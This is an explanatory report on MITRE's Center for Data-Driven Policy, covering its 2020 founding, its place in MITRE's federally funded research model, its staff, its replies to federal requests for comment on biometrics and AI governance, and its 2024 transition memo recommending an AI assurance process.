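# MITRE's Center for Data-Driven Policy: founding, mission, leadership and work on AI

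## How the centre was founded, who led it and where it sat in MITRE

The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, set up the Center for Data-Driven Policy on 22 September 2020 to give policymakers nonpartisan advice drawn from its technical work. The centre's staff wrote papers, answered federal agencies' requests for comment and prepared advice for incoming administrations, and artificial intelligence became one of their main subjects. The staff was small and relied mostly on expertise from the rest of MITRE, which has about 10,000 people and gets almost all its funding from the federal government.

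### MITRE and the FFRDC model

MITRE dates from 1958. Its chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, said in ChinaTalk's *MITRE on National S&T Strategy* that its first task was to help spin an air defence programme out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MITRE's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists revenue of $2.48 billion and 10,374 employees. Impala's *The MITRE Corporation*, a breakdown of the same return, puts government grants at $2.46 billion, more than 99 per cent of revenue.

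Most of this money pays for federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which federal agencies fund and outside organisations run. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a background paper for Congress, traces the model to the Second World War, when the government needed scientists and engineers but struggled to recruit them under civil-service rules on pay and hiring. She counts 41 FFRDCs sponsored by 12 agencies as of February 2026, and reports that they did over $31 billion of federally financed research and development in fiscal year 2024. Twenty-six are laboratories, five do systems engineering, and ten are "study and analysis" centres, which advise agencies on policy and strategy. According to Clancy, MITRE's own FFRDCs do research or systems engineering, so a unit devoted to policy was something of a departure for the company.

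MITRE (2025) lists six FFRDCs under its management:

| FFRDC | Sponsor |
|---|---|
| National Security Engineering Center | Department of Defense |
| Center for Advanced Aviation System Development | Federal Aviation Administration |
| Center for Enterprise Modernization | Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service, with Veterans Affairs, Social Security and Commerce as co-sponsors |
| Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | Department of Homeland Security |
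| The Health FFRDC | Department of Health and Human Services |
| National Cybersecurity FFRDC | National Institute of Standards and Technology |

When the Center for Data-Driven Policy opened, there was also a seventh, for the federal courts. The policy centre is not on the list, and MITRE named no sponsoring agency for it at the launch. It is also not among the four programme areas for which MITRE gave spending figures in its 2024 return, so its budget is hard to establish.

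Under the government's purchasing rules, set out in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, an FFRDC gets more access to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data, than an ordinary contractor. In return it must act in the public interest, "with objectivity and independence", and stay free of organisational conflicts of interest. It may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms, because an adviser that has read every bidder's confidential papers could hardly bid fairly itself. MITRE's *FFRDCs—A Primer* (2025) treats this separation from the market as central to the model, since FFRDCs neither make nor sell the systems that agencies buy. Gallo notes that the ban on competing covers only the FFRDC and not its parent organisation, but MITRE says publicly that the whole company does not compete with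 industry.

The origin of the rule on lobbying is less clear. *Presidential Transition*, MITRE's web page for incoming officials, describes the company as "prohibited from lobbying" but does not name the law behind the ban. Charitable status alone would not impose one, because charities of MITRE's type must state on their tax form whether they lobbied, and there is a schedule for those that did. (MITRE reported that it had not.) The regulation's general policy on FFRDCs has no lobbying clause either, though the duty of objectivity also weighs against lobbying. The ban still allows plenty of contact with politicians. MITRE's staff testify at hearings, and a Government Relations team is the company's main liaison with Congress, according to MITRE's *Work With Us*.

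This arrangement gives MITRE its expertise but also makes it dependent on the agencies it serves. Its engineers see the data, systems and failures of several departments from the inside, and those same agencies decide whether the work continues. A sponsoring agreement under the Federal Acquisition Regulation runs for at most five years at a time, and, as MITRE explains in its primer, the head of the agency decides after a review whether to renew it. Congress also commonly caps the number of staff-years. MITRE's fact sheet describes FFRDCs as "funded by the government but not controlled by it". That is a fair description of their legal position, but the rules deal with commercial conflicts of interest, and a company with one large customer still has an interest in keeping that customer. The centre's 2024 memos raise the question of whether its advice favoured MITRE's own programmes.

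### The launch in September 2020

For most of its history, MITRE did not voice its own opinions publicly. Clancy told ChinaTalk that the company used to have no independent point of view because its job was to help agencies form theirs. A colleague had told the interviewer that, five years earlier, MITRE employed a communications officer whose job was to say "no comment". Clancy gave two reasons for the change. Sponsors had begun to want MITRE to explain their needs to investors and industry. Also, some subjects, such as semiconductors, belong to no single agency, so advice on them has to go to the White House and Congress as well.

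James Cook, MITRE's vice president for strategic engagement and partnerships, assembled the centre's team. Beverly Ortega Babers, an early member, told Upham in *Moving Forward Using Data-Driven Policies* that she joined MITRE in 2019 to help Cook prepare the company for the 2020 election. She found that he was also building a team to launch a policy centre before the vote. Babers calls the overlap a coincidence, but the timing was useful because the election would bring in new officials who needed briefing, whoever won.

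MITRE (2020) announced the centre six weeks before the election. Jason Providakes, then president and chief executive, said that MITRE wanted to expand the role of research in policy through its experience, its technology and its "unique access to data". Dave Powner, the new centre's executive director, promised that it would neither lobby nor take political positions. The company announced a first set of six white papers for the following weeks:

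- *Framework for Developing and Implementing Data-Driven, Actionable Policy*
- *Actionable Ethics for Fairness in AI*
- *Delivering Mission Outcomes Through Digital Transformation*, on speeding up the replacement of old technology
- *Will We Be Ready for our Next Crisis?*, on the use of models in decisions
- *Strengthening Our Resilience to Environmental Change Is a National Security Imperative*
- *Achieving Transformational Customer Experience*

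AI was also on the programme for the launch event, which MITRE scheduled for the Thursday of the same week. Powner described the programme in a radio interview with Federal News Network. Two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Will Hurd and the Democrat Robin Kelly, were to discuss their congressional resolution on AI, which they had worked on with the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. MITRE staff had sat on the think tank's expert panel. Dan Chenok of the IBM Center for the Business of Government would then moderate a discussion of ethical AI between Mignon Clyburn and Chuck Howell of MITRE. Clyburn, a former member of the Federal Communications Commission, sat on the National Security Commission on AI at the time, and Howell was already supporting the work of both that commission and the think tank.

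The paper on AI, *Actionable Ethics for Fairness in AI*, was by two MITRE specialists, Petrozzino and Shapiro. Its central idea is "ethical debt", which an agency incurs when it designs or uses an AI system without first looking for ethical problems and reducing them. Engineers use "technical debt" for the later problems caused by shortcuts in software, which mostly affect the organisation that took them, whereas much of the harm from ethical debt falls on outsiders. One of the paper's examples is a commercial algorithm for finding patients in need of extra care, which favoured healthier White patients over sicker Black ones. Another is "automation bias", in which a tool meant to assist a human decision-maker ends up making the decision.

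Petrozzino and Shapiro thought that statements of principle were too general to help developers, and that statistical corrections to a model could miss how people would use it. They proposed a Lifecycle Ethical Analysis, in which ethical reasoning runs alongside the engineering work from start to finish and each informs the other. The first question is whether the agency should build the system at all. They wanted agencies to train staff by role, set up mixed teams and adapt existing assessments, such as those for privacy, with guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for how federal agencies operate. They reported no test of whether the method leads to fairer systems, and acknowledged that some of the tools it needed might not exist yet.

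MITRE's later advice repeatedly uses the term "AI assurance" for a process, run over an AI system's whole life, that gives justified confidence that the system works with acceptable risk. Clancy mentioned it to ChinaTalk as an example of work that industry and venture capital were neglecting and that federal money could support.

### What "data-driven" was supposed to add

Congress had already passed a law on evidence-based policymaking, and federal agencies were hiring chief data officers, so the radio host, Tom Temin, asked Cook and Powner what a new centre could bring. Cook answered that to him data-driven policy meant using statistics, models, simulations and experiments to measure the effects of a decision before it is made.

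Temin gave the example of improper payments, which the government should not have made or made in the wrong amount. He put them at $125 billion to $130 billion a year, much of it in the health programmes Medicare and Medicaid. The agency in charge of those programmes was already analysing its data to find where fraud might be occurring. Cook proposed also using simulations to test changes before an agency adopted them. For example, a simulation could estimate how far a new way of checking eligibility for a benefit would reduce errors and fraud. Agencies could test changes to the rules themselves in the same way as changes to office procedures. Cook added that MITRE could experiment with data the government did not yet hold, to see whether obtaining it would make a material difference. He was describing an intention, and did not report any simulation of this kind that had already changed a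 payment rule.

Powner would lead a small dedicated team, which would bring in experts from MITRE's seven FFRDCs, its laboratories and its internal research programme as subjects required. Powner (2020), in *Testimony of David Powner*, had listed the seven sponsors for a House subcommittee the month before. They included the federal court system, the only FFRDC sponsor outside the executive branch. By January 2022, when he testified again, there were six and the courts were no longer on the list.

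MITRE's structure made this kind of borrowing easier. Clancy said that half the company is organised by technical discipline, like a university, and the other half by agency and mission. Projects draw staff from both halves, so an AI specialist may have worked for several agencies and can tell a policy writer where the same problem has come up before.

Cook expected the centre to publish papers, hold events, help agencies with particular problems and give research grants to universities. It did publish papers and hold events. In June 2021, for instance, the centre and MITRE's Social Justice Platform held *Achieving Equity through Data-Driven Policy*, a meeting on how agencies could carry out a presidential order on racial equity. It is less clear whether the centre gave any grants. MITRE as a whole reported paying none in 2023 or 2024, although it could have paid universities through research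 contracts reported under another heading.

Powner said Cook's staff already informed Congress, OMB and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House office that advises the president on science and technology. The centre was to widen and strengthen that work, which neither Cook nor Powner presented as new to MITRE.

### Powner's framework for making policy

Powner wrote the first of the six papers himself, and its title gained a word before publication. *Framework for Developing and Implementing Data Driven, Actionable, Equitable Policy* (Powner, 2020) borrows from work by the OECD and the government of New Zealand and divides policymaking into planning, development and implementation. Each stage has a checklist, and the three checklists have 23 items in total.

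In planning, officials define the problem and the measures of success, record a baseline, estimate costs and look for downstream effects. They also ask whether the agency can carry out the policy. Powner's example of a planning failure is HealthCare.gov, the insurance website for the Affordable Care Act of 2010. Engineers eventually fixed the site, late and well over budget, but he argued that managers could have done more during planning to assess whether the government could build it.

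In development, officials test the proposal by seeking dissenting views as well as support, checking the data for bias, comparing rival solutions and consulting the people who will have to run the policy. Powner recommended using models and simulations "when appropriate" and disclosing their assumptions. He gave the example of COVID-19 forecasts, which varied widely depending on their data and assumptions, so anyone using them to distribute protective equipment needed to know what those assumptions were. Simulation, which Cook had focused on in his radio answer, is one of the 23 items, and most of the others concern good administration.

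Implementation means naming who must do what by when, publishing the means of enforcement, and measuring results against expectations. Powner's example of success was the scorecard for the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA), a 2014 law on how agencies buy and manage computer systems. Starting in November 2015, a House committee graded each agency on its compliance and published the grades. Powner credited the grades and the publicity with improving management across the government.

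Powner (2022), in *Testimony of David Powner*, told Congress that when the committee first graded agencies on software licences, in June 2017, two received an A, one a C and 21 an F. By December 2020 all of them had an A, and the committee dropped the category. He also credited the law with saving billions of dollars by consolidating data centres and cutting duplicate systems and licences. He was not a neutral judge, since he had helped to draft the law and create the scorecard. His testimony also attributes the success to persistent hearings, support from both parties, OMB's guidance and budgets, and the work of the agencies' own technology chiefs. The grades do not separate the scorecard's effect from the effects of these other factors. Powner later told Federal News Network, as quoted on MITRE's *Federal News Network* page, that the grades themselves did not matter and that the real test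 was progress in outcomes.

He labelled the framework version 1.0 and asked policymakers to try it in pilot projects that would reveal its gaps. His 2022 testimony better illustrates what the centre could do in practice. He proposed retiring more of the categories in which agencies had matured and grading agencies on newer problems, including their oldest and least secure systems. One possible measure he offered the congressional committee drew on MITRE research, which had found that systems written in five or more programming languages are expensive to maintain and more vulnerable to security breaches.

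### The leaders and their staff

Powner came to the job from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. He first worked there from 1988 to 1999, according to the National Academy of Public Administration's *David Powner*, then spent three years at the telephone company Qwest and returned in 2002 as director for information technology. He held that post until he moved to MITRE in 2018. He testified to Congress more than 100 times. He had investigated why government computer projects fail, and the framework emphasises baselines, named responsibility and published results, as an auditor might. He went back to GAO in October 2025.

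Duane Blackburn led the centre's work on science and technology policy. According to the biography in KuppingerCole's *Duane Blackburn*, he had spent eight years at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under two administrations, where he worked on identity among other subjects. He specialised in biometrics, the recognition of people by fingerprints, faces and other bodily features, and had led government-wide strategies through the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates research policy between agencies. That background suited him to work on requests for information (RFIs), public notices in which agencies invite comment on questions before making policy. The centre regularly responded to RFIs, and Blackburn, who had worked in the office that issued some of them, was the contact for MITRE's replies. An unsigned profile calls him the centre's deputy director,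 but the 2022 biography gives his title as science and technology policy lead.

Babers had spent 27 years in the departments of Justice, Treasury and Education, and ran the Treasury's side of the 2016–2017 presidential transition. That meant preparing neutral accounts of the department's budgets, risks, successes and failures for the incoming team, which is close to what the centre later did for government as a whole. She started as a principal strategist and, according to MITRE's *Beverly Ortega Babers*, became director of domestic policy. Chris Folk directed cybersecurity policy and, according to MITRE's *Chris Folk*, had earlier been a deputy to the head of a group of more than 1,000 MITRE cyber experts.

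Jared Banks joined in January 2024 after two decades in government, mostly as a diplomat, with postings including Afghanistan and Brazil. In Schiavone's *Ever the Diplomat, Jared Banks Brings Deep Policy Experience to MITRE's Mission*, he recalls that State Department colleagues had thought of him as a science and technology man, but among MITRE's engineers he found he was "definitely a policy guy". For a paper on cyber defence addressed to the next administration, he consulted dozens of experts across the company and combined their views into one set of recommendations. This is the clearest account of how the borrowing that Cook had described worked in one case.

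### The reporting line and the sister centre

The centre was initially in Cook's part of the company. Powner ran it while remaining director of strategic engagement and partnerships. This made the staff who managed MITRE's relations with government, industry and universities responsible for policy advice, while the technical experts remained in the FFRDCs and laboratories.

In May 2022, MITRE opened a second centre with an interest in policy, the Center for Strategic Competition (MITRE, 2022). It was to study rivalry between states, short of armed conflict, in technology, economics, policy and military affairs. Beth Meinert, a MITRE vice president, said it built on two years of work on a framework and a set of analysis tools. Banks worked for both centres, and their subjects overlapped, above all in AI. At the launch, Clancy named AI among the technologies that had become as important to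 national security as military strength.

In September 2022 MITRE put the two centres under one executive. It hired Cedric Sims from the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton for the new post of senior vice president for enterprise innovation and integration. Sims had earlier held leadership roles at the Department of Homeland Security and the Secret Service. He took charge of corporate strategy and computing services, and was also to direct the research MITRE delivered through the two centres. MITRE did not mention Cook or Powner in the announcement, so it is uncertain whether Powner now reported directly to Sims. Powner remained executive director and was still giving interviews under that title in July 2024, according to a photograph caption in GovExec's *Dave Powner returns to GAO* (2025).

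## How the centre answered federal requests for comment, 2022 to 2024

About 20 of the centre's replies to federal requests for information from 2022 to 2024 are still on public websites. Their subjects range from weather services to digital currency, and seven are about AI. MITRE could use the replies to give agencies advice that nobody had commissioned, although the agencies chose the questions.

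### From an agency's questions to a MITRE position

When an agency issued an RFI, the centre led what MITRE calls a "cross-MITRE analysis", a search of the company's existing government work for relevant data and evidence. The cover listed Blackburn as the contact, with the centre's name underneath, but the reply represented MITRE as a whole.

MITRE also put a short summary of each reply on its website. By October 2022, when MITRE answered a request about data for measuring racial equity, the summaries had three standard headings: what is the issue, what did we do, and what did we find? The page for its January 2022 reply on biometrics does not have them. The summaries leave out which specialists contributed and where they disagreed, so an outsider cannot tell how much of an answer rested on measurement and how much on professional judgement.

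Officials considered only the first ten pages of each response to a 2022 request on privacy-enhancing technologies, according to NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research.

### The biometrics reply of January 2022

In October 2021 OSTP asked for information on biometric technologies to help it write an "AI Bill of Rights". It asked how the public and private sectors used face recognition and similar tools, and who governed that use. According to Biometric Update's *Federal research contractor wants a fence between identity and emotion biometrics*, OSTP grouped systems that verify who a person is with systems that infer a person's mental or emotional state.

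MITRE (2022) replied on 14 January and objected first to this definition. It wanted OSTP to use "biometrics" only for recognising people. It said that inferring emotion or intent was a different technology with different risks, and that medicine used the word differently, for any biological data. When a border system compares a traveller's face with a visa photograph, the result can be checked against a right answer, but it is much harder to establish what someone was feeling. Biometric Update's article mentions critics who say that emotions are fleeting, and adds that facial expressions vary with gender and culture.

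MITRE asked OSTP to return to the National Science and Technology Council's glossary, which most agencies had followed for fifteen years and which had contributed to international standards. Blackburn had coordinated such work at OSTP, as MITRE disclosed in its reply, so he was partly defending a system he had helped run.

Its evidence came from existing standards and test programmes, with no new experiment. The central argument was that three types of test answer different questions:

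- A technology evaluation runs algorithms on a large standard set of data and compares them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known ones.
- A scenario evaluation tries out a whole system, with live volunteers, in a mock-up of the place where it will work.
- An operational evaluation studies a system already in use, and usually measures cost, delays and users' experience more than accuracy.

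MITRE complained that commentators took error rates from the first type and presented them as what would happen at an airport or a police station, where cameras, staff and procedures all affect the result. It also warned that a "true match rate" can't be interpreted without the false match rate, because an operator who loosens a system's threshold to accept more genuine matches will usually accept more impostors too. Tests on a few dozen people, it said, were too small to be reliable, since the main technologies now made so few errors.

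The reply treated bias in the same way. MITRE accepted that it matters when an algorithm performs worse for some demographic groups. But it argued that a careful designer could still build a fair system around such an algorithm, and that a careless or prejudiced one could build an unfair system around an algorithm with no measurable difference between groups. This is a good reason to test whole systems, but a weaker reason to worry less about the algorithm, because the designer has to know about the flaw and correct for it.

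MITRE did not always meet its own standards for evidence. It told OSTP to ignore evaluations that others could not repeat, but did not name the few widely cited ones that it said failed this test. It also wrote that there was no "biometric surveillance" function, only several connected systems that each search a database. That is correct as engineering, but people who object to mass surveillance object to how the systems are used, whatever the components are called.

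Biometric Update's *Biometrics experts plead for scientific foundation to White House policy* reported that Blackburn had complained on LinkedIn about the "staggering amount of mis- and disinformation" reaching policymakers. MITRE used almost the same words in its formal reply and blamed advocates on both sides. It also told OSTP that the office's public listening sessions had been useful for hearing people's concerns and emotions but had lacked the accuracy that policymaking needs. Biometric Update noted that MITRE had not explained how a mixed definition would lead to bad decisions, and that MITRE researchers had themselves filed a patent on a speculative method for guessing a person's name from a photograph.

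Respondents disagreed about how to define biometrics. The Future of Privacy Forum's *When is a Biometric No Longer a Biometric?* counts more than 130 responses to OSTP and finds broad agreement about tools that identify people, but a clear split over how far the law should cover tools that detect or characterise physical traits. FedScoop's *MITRE* identified the narrower definition as the centre's main request. OSTP's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published in October 2022, set out five non-binding principles for automated systems but did not include biometrics among the terms it defined.

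### The AI replies

The centre had the same worry about AI in general. In its reply on the national plan for AI research, MITRE wrote that advocates bombarded policymakers with claims that varied widely in accuracy, and that AI policy should not rest on "political objectives, fantasy, or fear". OSTP updated the plan in 2023. *MITRE Response to 2025 National AI R&D Strategic Plan RFI*, by Garris, Robbins and colleagues, records that the government asked for comments in 2025 on revising it again.

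In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, asked how to hold AI systems and their makers accountable. MITRE's main finding was that proposals to regulate AI had multiplied within six months with no common framework to connect them. It advised NTIA to map how its plans would depend on and support other regulators' work. It also wanted people who used AI carelessly to face consequences, so that responsibility would not fall only on developers.

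NTIA published its report in March 2024. It recommended more disclosure, guidelines for auditors and independent evaluation of high-risk systems, and described how these could feed into liability, regulation and market pressure. This partly provided the map MITRE wanted. The report could only make recommendations, so any action depended on Congress and other agencies.

In July 2023, MITRE sent OSTP a reply on a proposed national AI strategy. ExecutiveGov reported that its main request was for the country to approach collaboration on AI as a whole and stop treating each project separately. MITRE (2023) also argued that an agency deciding whether to adopt AI should compare it with current practice, which has its own errors and biases, rather than with a perfect system. MITRE reused this argument later that year.

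#### OMB's rules for agencies

The centre's most detailed advice on how government should manage AI went to OMB, which had drafted a memorandum telling agencies how to carry out President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. MITRE (2023) replied on 5 December. It supported the draft's division of work between the White House and the agencies, but its leading recommendation was that someone should connect the two and keep doing so when administrations changed. Its suggestions for the job included a federal coordination office, a consortium and an FFRDC, and it offered to advise OMB on the choice. MITRE operates FFRDCs, so it might be paid to run one of the options it suggested.

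Much of the rest concerned the chief AI officers whom the draft required agencies to appoint. MITRE wanted OMB to define a minimum set of powers for them and let each agency add to it. It thought the officers should have a say in spending on AI without controlling all of the money. It also asked for two specific changes:

- OMB wanted the officers in large agencies to hold senior executive rank from the start. MITRE thought few people had both the rank and the knowledge, and proposed making the rank a goal to reach by a set date.
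- OMB wanted the chief AI officer to be vice-chair of each agency's AI governance board. MITRE warned that this could stop agencies from using boards they already had.

OMB made neither change. Its final memorandum, M-24-10 of March 2024, kept the rank requirement for large agencies and the rule on vice-chairs, although an agency could adapt an existing board to comply.

MITRE also objected that the draft did not treat AI assurance separately. It left this objection out of the overall recommendations in its summary, but wrote in the full reply that governing AI without assurance was "not feasible". OMB did not add the term to its definitions, but it did require testing before use and monitoring afterwards for systems that could affect people's rights or safety. These requirements cover much of what AI assurance involves, and the draft had already proposed minimum practices of this kind.

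Based on discussions with federal staff, MITRE warned that agencies were probably underestimating the cost of assuring AI systems. It sensibly recommended pilot projects to find out what the work would cost, but gave no estimate of its own. That is odd for a centre founded to promote data-driven policy, at a company that works in so many agencies.

#### NIST's questions about safety and standards

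The same executive order gave NIST many tasks. In its reply of 2 February 2024, MITRE (2024) urged NIST to treat them as one programme, modelled on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide that organisations adapt to their particular risks. Under the method MITRE proposed for AI, developers would first break down and rank a system's risks in the setting where people will use it. They would then investigate the most important risks, if necessary by simulating the task, and finally add what they learned to a shared body of knowledge.

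The reply gave the most detail on red-teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. MITRE recommended that the attackers work with the people who build and defend the system, and repeat the exercise as the system develops. A team would study the model and its points of access, choose an attack, carry it out and measure how badly it disrupted the system's real task. MITRE acknowledged that red-teaming can reveal that an attack works without showing what happened inside the model, and that it can miss weaknesses nobody has discovered yet. It also cited research that found watermarks and detectors for AI-made content easy to get around.

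For evaluation standards, the centre reused the three types of test from its biometrics reply almost unchanged, a good example of how a central policy office can carry a lesson from one field to another. It also used the reply to promote MITRE's own projects: a new laboratory for AI assurance, the ATLAS database of attacks on AI, and a testing framework written for the Defense Department.

MITRE discloses in its summary that it runs two FFRDCs for NIST and its parent, the Department of Commerce, both with roles in carrying out the order. In the reply's introduction, it mentions only "multiple" FFRDCs and does not name these sponsors. MITRE was therefore advising one of its sponsors on work in which MITRE already had a part.

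In July 2024 NIST published a profile on generative AI, which applied its existing AI Risk Management Framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. The profile focused particularly on testing before release, the origin of content and the disclosure of incidents. MITRE's reply had covered similar subjects, but NIST had asked about them in its request. NIST also issued separate documents on secure development, synthetic content and international standards, so its work only partly matched the single programme MITRE wanted.

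#### Buying AI

In its December reply, MITRE had criticised OMB for giving little guidance on buying AI. The executive order already required OMB to address AI purchasing separately, and OMB asked for comments on it in 2024. MITRE advised agencies to start with standard purchasing practices, which they could adapt for AI. It wanted more use of "Other Transaction" authority, which allows some agencies to make agreements outside normal contracting rules and can attract companies that do not usually sell to the government. It also proposed a training and certification programme for the officials who buy AI.

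That autumn, OMB issued M-24-18, its memorandum on buying AI. In it, OMB told agencies to involve technical, legal and privacy staff in purchases, encourage competition and avoid dependence on one supplier. OMB and MITRE thus agreed that AI purchases needed special treatment.

#### After January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he ordered an AI Action Plan, which MITRE described as intended to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from holding back private innovation. The centre also responded to the request for comment on that plan, in March. The same order required OMB to revise both of its memoranda, and in April OMB replaced them with M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it.

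Much of the earlier policy remained in place. Agencies still had to have chief AI officers and governance boards, and OMB kept extra safeguards for what it now called "high-impact" AI. The new memoranda put more weight on rapid adoption and on buying American products. In 2023 MITRE had told OMB that its draft included too little about the benefits of using AI, so on this point the Trump administration's policy was closer to MITRE's advice than the Biden administration's had been. NIST's profile, which was voluntary guidance, remained available after the order was revoked. MITRE had hoped that NIST's AI Safety Institute would use its method. In June 2025 the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

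### How much of the agenda was AI?

AI was the most common subject among the 20 surviving replies. Seven were about AI, or nine counting two closely related ones.

| Subject | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Year uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Related to AI (biometrics, privacy assessments) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cybersecurity | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Other subjects | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
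| **Total** | **6** | **8** | **5** | **1** | **20** |

The first row includes the AI replies already described and MITRE's comments on plans for a National AI Research Resource. In a related reply on privacy, which followed from Biden's AI order, MITRE told OMB that the government's privacy assessments were inadequate for modern risks and that agencies should build privacy into systems from the start.

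The cybersecurity replies covered federal research priorities, conflicting regulations, open-source software, rules for defence contractors and the resilience of physical infrastructure. Only the infrastructure reply has no clear year. The other subjects were privacy-enhancing technologies, equitable data, federal weather services, digital assets, technical standards and digital twins, which are virtual models of physical things. MITRE recommended common terminology for digital twins and a national repository where researchers could share models and data.

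AI's share of the replies hardly changed: two of six in 2022, three of eight in 2023 and two of five in 2024. The source of the questions did change. Four of the nine replies in the first two rows, all from December 2023 or later, resulted from Biden's executive order, so the centre's work on AI in those months largely followed the White House's.

Nine of the 20 replies are dated. For most of the others, the table uses the year the agency's comment period closed. For example, it dates the digital assets reply to 2023, based on OSTP's *Request for Information; Digital Assets Research and Development* (2023). A reply on scientific integrity predates the 2022 to 2024 period.

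The count is far from complete. The address of the centre's publications page now leads to MITRE's *Policy and Thought Leadership*, a general page with no catalogue. Eight of the replies have MITRE release numbers from three series, such as 22-01891-22 for the reply on AI strategy. If the last two digits run in sequence, MITRE released at least 53 documents in these series between January 2022 and February 2024. The table has only 16 replies from those months. Some of the missing documents may be papers or other publications, but if many are replies to RFIs, the true share about AI could be well above or below a third.

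## The 2024 presidential transition memos and their advice on AI regulation

For the 2024 election, the centre published a series of short papers for whoever took office in January 2025. It chose the subjects itself, whereas its replies to federal agencies answered questions others had chosen.

### The series and its readers

The centre wrote the papers for both parties' transition teams, according to *2024 Presidential Transition*, the MITRE web page that carried them. It also gave its advice to the White House, nonpartisan "good government" organisations, and the General Services Administration official who coordinates presidential transitions.

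MITRE added papers as the campaign went on. The page first had eleven subject headings, and MITRE later added a twelfth for defence and intelligence. One heading is AI, and the others include the running of the Executive Office of the President, space, supply chains and the radio spectrum. Unlike the other papers, those on identity security record what participants said at a workshop in June 2024 and do not give MITRE's formal view.

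The AI memo, dated July 2024, is a five-page working brief. It makes a case for action, briefly describes the difficulties, and then gives recommendations and a timetable. The recommendations appear under the heading "Data-Driven", but MITRE included no measurements or cost estimates. All four sources it listed were its own, including its December 2023 reply to OMB.

### Nine recommendations and a timetable

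In MITRE's *Assuring AI Security and Safety Through AI Regulation* (2024), the centre advised the next administration to:

1. Improve communication between the White House and the agencies that carry out its AI policy, using existing committees or, if necessary, a new one that includes industry.
2. Require an AI assurance process suited to each sector, with a written plan for each system.
3. Support an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), which would collect and study real incidents.
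4. Monitor how adversaries use AI, and keep testing American AI systems by attacking them.
5. Issue an executive order on audit trails and disclosure by developers.
6. Support research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), and refine the law on systems that act independently.
7. Strengthen plans for protecting critical infrastructure, and set up a task force to propose changes to regulation.
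8. Let agencies choose their own ways of governing AI, above a minimum standard.
9. Create a National AI Center of Excellence to coordinate all this.

| Period | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| First 100 days | Review White House committees; start work with industry, universities and regulators; begin issuing directives on AI assurance |
| First six months | Monitor early use of the assurance process; issue the executive order on audit trails; start the infrastructure reviews; write flexible guidelines for agencies |
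| First year | Secure more money for alignment research and infrastructure; put the audit rules into effect; finish the infrastructure plans; set up the task force or strengthen existing committees |

Monitoring and updates would continue after that. MITRE's timetable has no date for opening the Center of Excellence and omits the AI-ISAC and the monitoring of adversaries.

### The four-step assurance process

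The second recommendation is the most fully worked out. It comes from a paper published a month earlier by Robbins, Eris and colleagues (2024), in *AI Assurance*. They argue that it is hardly feasible to assure AI in general, because the risks depend on what people use it for. An assessor should therefore start from a particular task and take four steps:

1. **Discover assurance needs.** The assessor studies the task, the system, its surroundings and the ways people might misuse it, and asks those affected what could go wrong.
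2. **Characterise and prioritise risks.** Experts estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, and rank the harms by their effect on the task.
3. **Evaluate risks.** Testers measure the important ones, first in the algorithm, then in the whole system, with users and in real conditions.
4. **Manage risks.** The team changes the system or the way people use it, then tests again to see what risk remains.

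The results go into an AI Assurance Plan, which is kept for the life of the system. Its 13 components cover who is responsible for each task, what the system must do, which risks it carries, and how staff will monitor it, change it and deal with problems. After reading the plan, a buyer can still decide that the remaining risk is too high and reject the system.

In a hypothetical example, an agency wants an AI system to read applications for disability benefits and pick out the urgent ones. In the first step, the assessors talk to claims staff and applicants. They learn that some people send handwritten forms, and that busy staff might stop checking files the system marks as routine. In the second step, they rank a missed urgent claim as the worst error, because a very ill person could wait months for money, while a false alarm only wastes staff time.

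In the third step, they run the system on 1,000 old claims, of which 50 were urgent. It misses eight of the urgent claims, six of them handwritten, which exceeds the limit of two that the agency had set. In the fourth step, the agency decides that a person will read every handwritten form, which leaves two misses. Staff will also check a random sample of routine files each week. The plan records the remaining risk, names the official who can switch the system off, and requires a new test if the application form changes.

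MITRE tried the process on five real systems. Robbins and colleagues describe one in detail, a prototype hospital robot that finds a patient and measures vital signs with a camera. The two hazards that stood out were mistaking one patient for another and getting lost. The engineers redesigned the software so that a mix-up would require several unlikely failures at once, and they added an independent location check, similar to an indoor GPS. On a second pass they found 58 risks and tested them in simulation, on the robot and with human participants.

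Robbins and colleagues concluded that the risks were adequately controlled, but reported no error rates. They also wrote procedures for monitoring and changing the robot but did not put them into practice, so the pilot did not test how well the process protects people after a system goes into use. They acknowledged that there is no accepted standard for how much assurance a system needs, given the harm it could do, and compared the field to cybersecurity two decades earlier. The process is therefore a promising engineering method but a weak basis for the requirement that MITRE wanted the government to start imposing within 100 days.

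The Defense Department, at least, took an interest. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and Teague, 2025) developed the subject further. Kapusta is one of the MITRE engineers behind the 2024 paper, and Jin and Teague worked in the department's AI office.

### Sharing information about incidents

Information sharing and analysis centers let companies exchange warnings about threats, usually within one industry. MITRE wanted the AI center to investigate the causes of incidents and develop remedies, alongside a national database that organisations could report to anonymously. It would cover attacks and also failures caused by bias, misunderstanding or a gradual loss of accuracy. Anonymity makes companies more willing to report but prevents customers from learning which product failed.

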